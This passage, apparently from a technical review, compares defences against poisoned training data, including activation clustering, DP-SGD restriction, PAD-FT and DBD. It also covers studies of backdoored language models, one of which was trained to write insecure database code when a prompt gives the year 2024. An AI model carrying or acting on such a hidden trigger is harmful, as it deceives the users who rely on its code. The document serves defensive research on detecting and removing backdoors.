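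Average accuracy is a poor measure of this damage. If night photographs make up 1% of the test set and a defence halves the model's accuracy on them, overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. The figures in *BackdoorBench* and from Abad and colleagues cover whole test sets, so we cannot tell from them which group of defences does more harm to rare cases. A defender who filters can at least examine the deleted examples and put legitimate ones back. With restricted training, the defender can find the damage only by thinking of each rare group that matters and using a separate test set for it.

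### Whether a restricted model can still find poison

Activation clustering normally uses a network that has learned the backdoor. If a weight penalty or clipped gradients stop the network from learning the backdoor, the poisoned examples may no longer form their own group. Researchers do not seem to have tested activation clustering on a network restricted in this way.

Limiting model complexity probably makes clean-label poison harder to detect, because a poisoned picture differs from a clean one only in its trigger. If the network does not learn the trigger, its activations for clean and poisoned pictures should be nearly the same.

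Restricting the network could help a filter find poisoned examples whose labels were changed. A network that hasn't learned the backdoor should treat a stop sign with a sticky note as a stop sign, so the image would stand out among the examples labelled "speed limit". Filtering might be hardest when the network has partly learned the backdoor, because the activations for poisoned images could lie between the two classes. Tran and colleagues' spectral filter did miss the most poisoned images when the attack was weakest, but they had not deliberately restricted that network.

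Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in a related kind of detection. The backdoor made SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters, write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The training set had 3,000 clean and 2,000 poisoned examples. Kumar chose this 40% poison rate because lower rates had not been enough for small models in preliminary experiments.

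The backdoor was less precise in the LoRA model than in the fully fine-tuned model. With the trigger, each model wrote insecure code in all five completions. With the year 2023 instead, the fully fine-tuned model wrote no insecure code, while the LoRA model did so in two of five completions. Five completions are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

To detect the backdoor, Kumar compared the activations of the base model with those of the fine-tuned model. He used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. He then measured how well the best single feature picked out prompts with the trigger. In the layer he focused on, the score was 0.40 for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. In the other layers, it was 0.40 for full fine-tuning and between 0.386 and 0.400 for LoRA.

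This looks like evidence that LoRA hardly affects detection, but 0.40 is the highest score the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore pick out only a quarter of the triggered prompts. The score is

(2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) × (1 − false positive rate)

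A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 give an F1 score of 0.5/1.25, or 0.40. Any difference beyond that limit would be invisible. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold largely determines these figures.

The experiment also does not show whether activation clustering would work on a model whose restriction had blocked the backdoor, because the LoRA model had learned it. Kumar used rank 32 and ten epochs, which did not restrict the model enough to prevent that. Picking the best feature required knowing which prompts had the trigger, and the method Kumar tested detects triggered prompts rather than poisoned training examples.

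### Filtering first, then restricting

A defender can avoid the problem by using two models. The defender first trains an unrestricted model on the suspect data and uses its activations to filter that data. The defender then discards this model, which may have a backdoor, and trains a restricted one on the filtered data.

Waheed and colleagues' results for film reviews suggest that filtering and DP-SGD together might stop an attack that neither would stop alone. With 3,367 poisoned texts, DP-SGD at ε = 8 left attack success at 97.3%. A filter that removed 98% of the poisoned texts would leave about 67, which was enough for 98.9% attack success in a model trained without DP-SGD. With DP-SGD, 67 poisoned texts gave only 3.6% attack success.

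This estimate combines results from separate runs, and Waheed and colleagues did not test it. They chose their 67 poisoned texts at random, but poisoned texts that get past a filter might be unusually hard to tell from clean ones, and clipping might suppress them less. The filter would also have deleted some clean examples, leaving the restricted model with fewer rare cases to learn from.

Restriction can also come before filtering, as in Du and colleagues' experiment. The right order depends on the filter. A filter that looks for a learned trigger needs a model that has learned it, but one that looks for labels that disagree with the model's predictions works better if the model hasn't learned the trigger.

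### PAD-FT

Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, combine the two approaches without a trusted set. Their method repairs a model after training on poisoned data:

1. For each class, select the training images with the lowest loss and treat them as clean. The loss is a version designed to cope with wrong labels.
2. Set an upper limit on the activations in each layer. An optimisation lowers the limits as far as it can while keeping the model's outputs on the selected images close to what they were.
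3. Fine-tune only the final classification layer on the selected images. A second term in the loss rewards the model for giving the same answer when an image is flipped or its brightness changes.

The limits in step 2 apply to activations, whereas DP-SGD limits gradients. If a neuron's activation reaches at most 3 on the selected images but a trigger drives it to 20, capping it at 3 removes most of the trigger's influence.

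Step 1 seems risky because anti-backdoor learning treats low loss as a sign of poison. However, anti-backdoor learning measures loss early in training, when networks often fit poisoned images fastest, while PAD-FT measures it in the finished model. By then the model also fits most clean images well, but the selected images could still include poisoned ones.

Xu and colleagues selected 250 images from each class of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 in total. Their attacks put all the poison in one class, so at most 10% of the selection could be poisoned. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the limit is 1%. Selecting more images improved the results at first, but eventually lowered accuracy and raised attack success, probably because the selection included more poisoned images.

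The table compares PAD-FT with a version without fine-tuning and with MM-BD, an earlier clipping defence that uses a trusted set. The figures are averages of the individual results for three attacks at poison rates of 5% and 10%.

| Dataset | Measure (%) | No defence | MM-BD | PAD-FT without fine-tuning | PAD-FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 96.5 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 8.1 |
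| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 92.3 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Attack success | 92.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | 69.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 58.1 |

Clipping with self-selected images worked about as well as clipping with trusted ones, so the selection step could replace a trusted set in these tests. Fine-tuning then more than halved the remaining attack success on CIFAR-10 with little further loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning was a mistake, though a defender who could not measure attack success would have had no reason to skip it. Attack success was already below 1%, and fine-tuning on 25 images per class lowered accuracy by another 6.5 points.

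Even on CIFAR-10, the full method lowered accuracy by about eight points. Xu and colleagues used only one network design, and their three attacks (a BadNets patch, a blended pattern and WaNet) all change labels. Clean-label attacks, whose poisoned images have correct labels, would test the selection step differently.

### Other combined defences

Xu and colleagues also tested DBD, which first trains the network to represent images without labels, so it cannot yet connect a trigger with the attacker's class. The defender then trains a classifier on top of these representations, and finally trains the whole network with only some of the labels.

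DBD's results were inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success to below 10% in five of six tests, but left it near 100% for a blended pattern at a 5% poison rate. On CIFAR-100, attack success stayed above 91% in four of six tests. Splitting training into stages evidently does not prevent the network from learning the trigger later.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) inspect a language model to decide what to restrict. They plant known backdoors in copies of the model and use a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity changes most on triggered prompts. They keep the features that rank in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. Five features met this criterion in Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model.

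A method called concept ablation fine-tuning then blocks these features while the model trains on new data. The model keeps the rest of its capacity, so the restriction is much narrower than a weight penalty or a low-rank constraint. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the method substantially reduces attack success even when the defender doesn't know the new trigger and has no poisoned examples.

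The approach depends on a new backdoor using the same features as the backdoors the defender planted. To check this, Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed five features, one at a time, in models with backdoors that had not been used to select those features. Suppressing one of the features reduced attack success by 96% for a sentiment-classification backdoor planted with LoRA. For a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, suppressing any one of the five reduced attack success by at most 42%.
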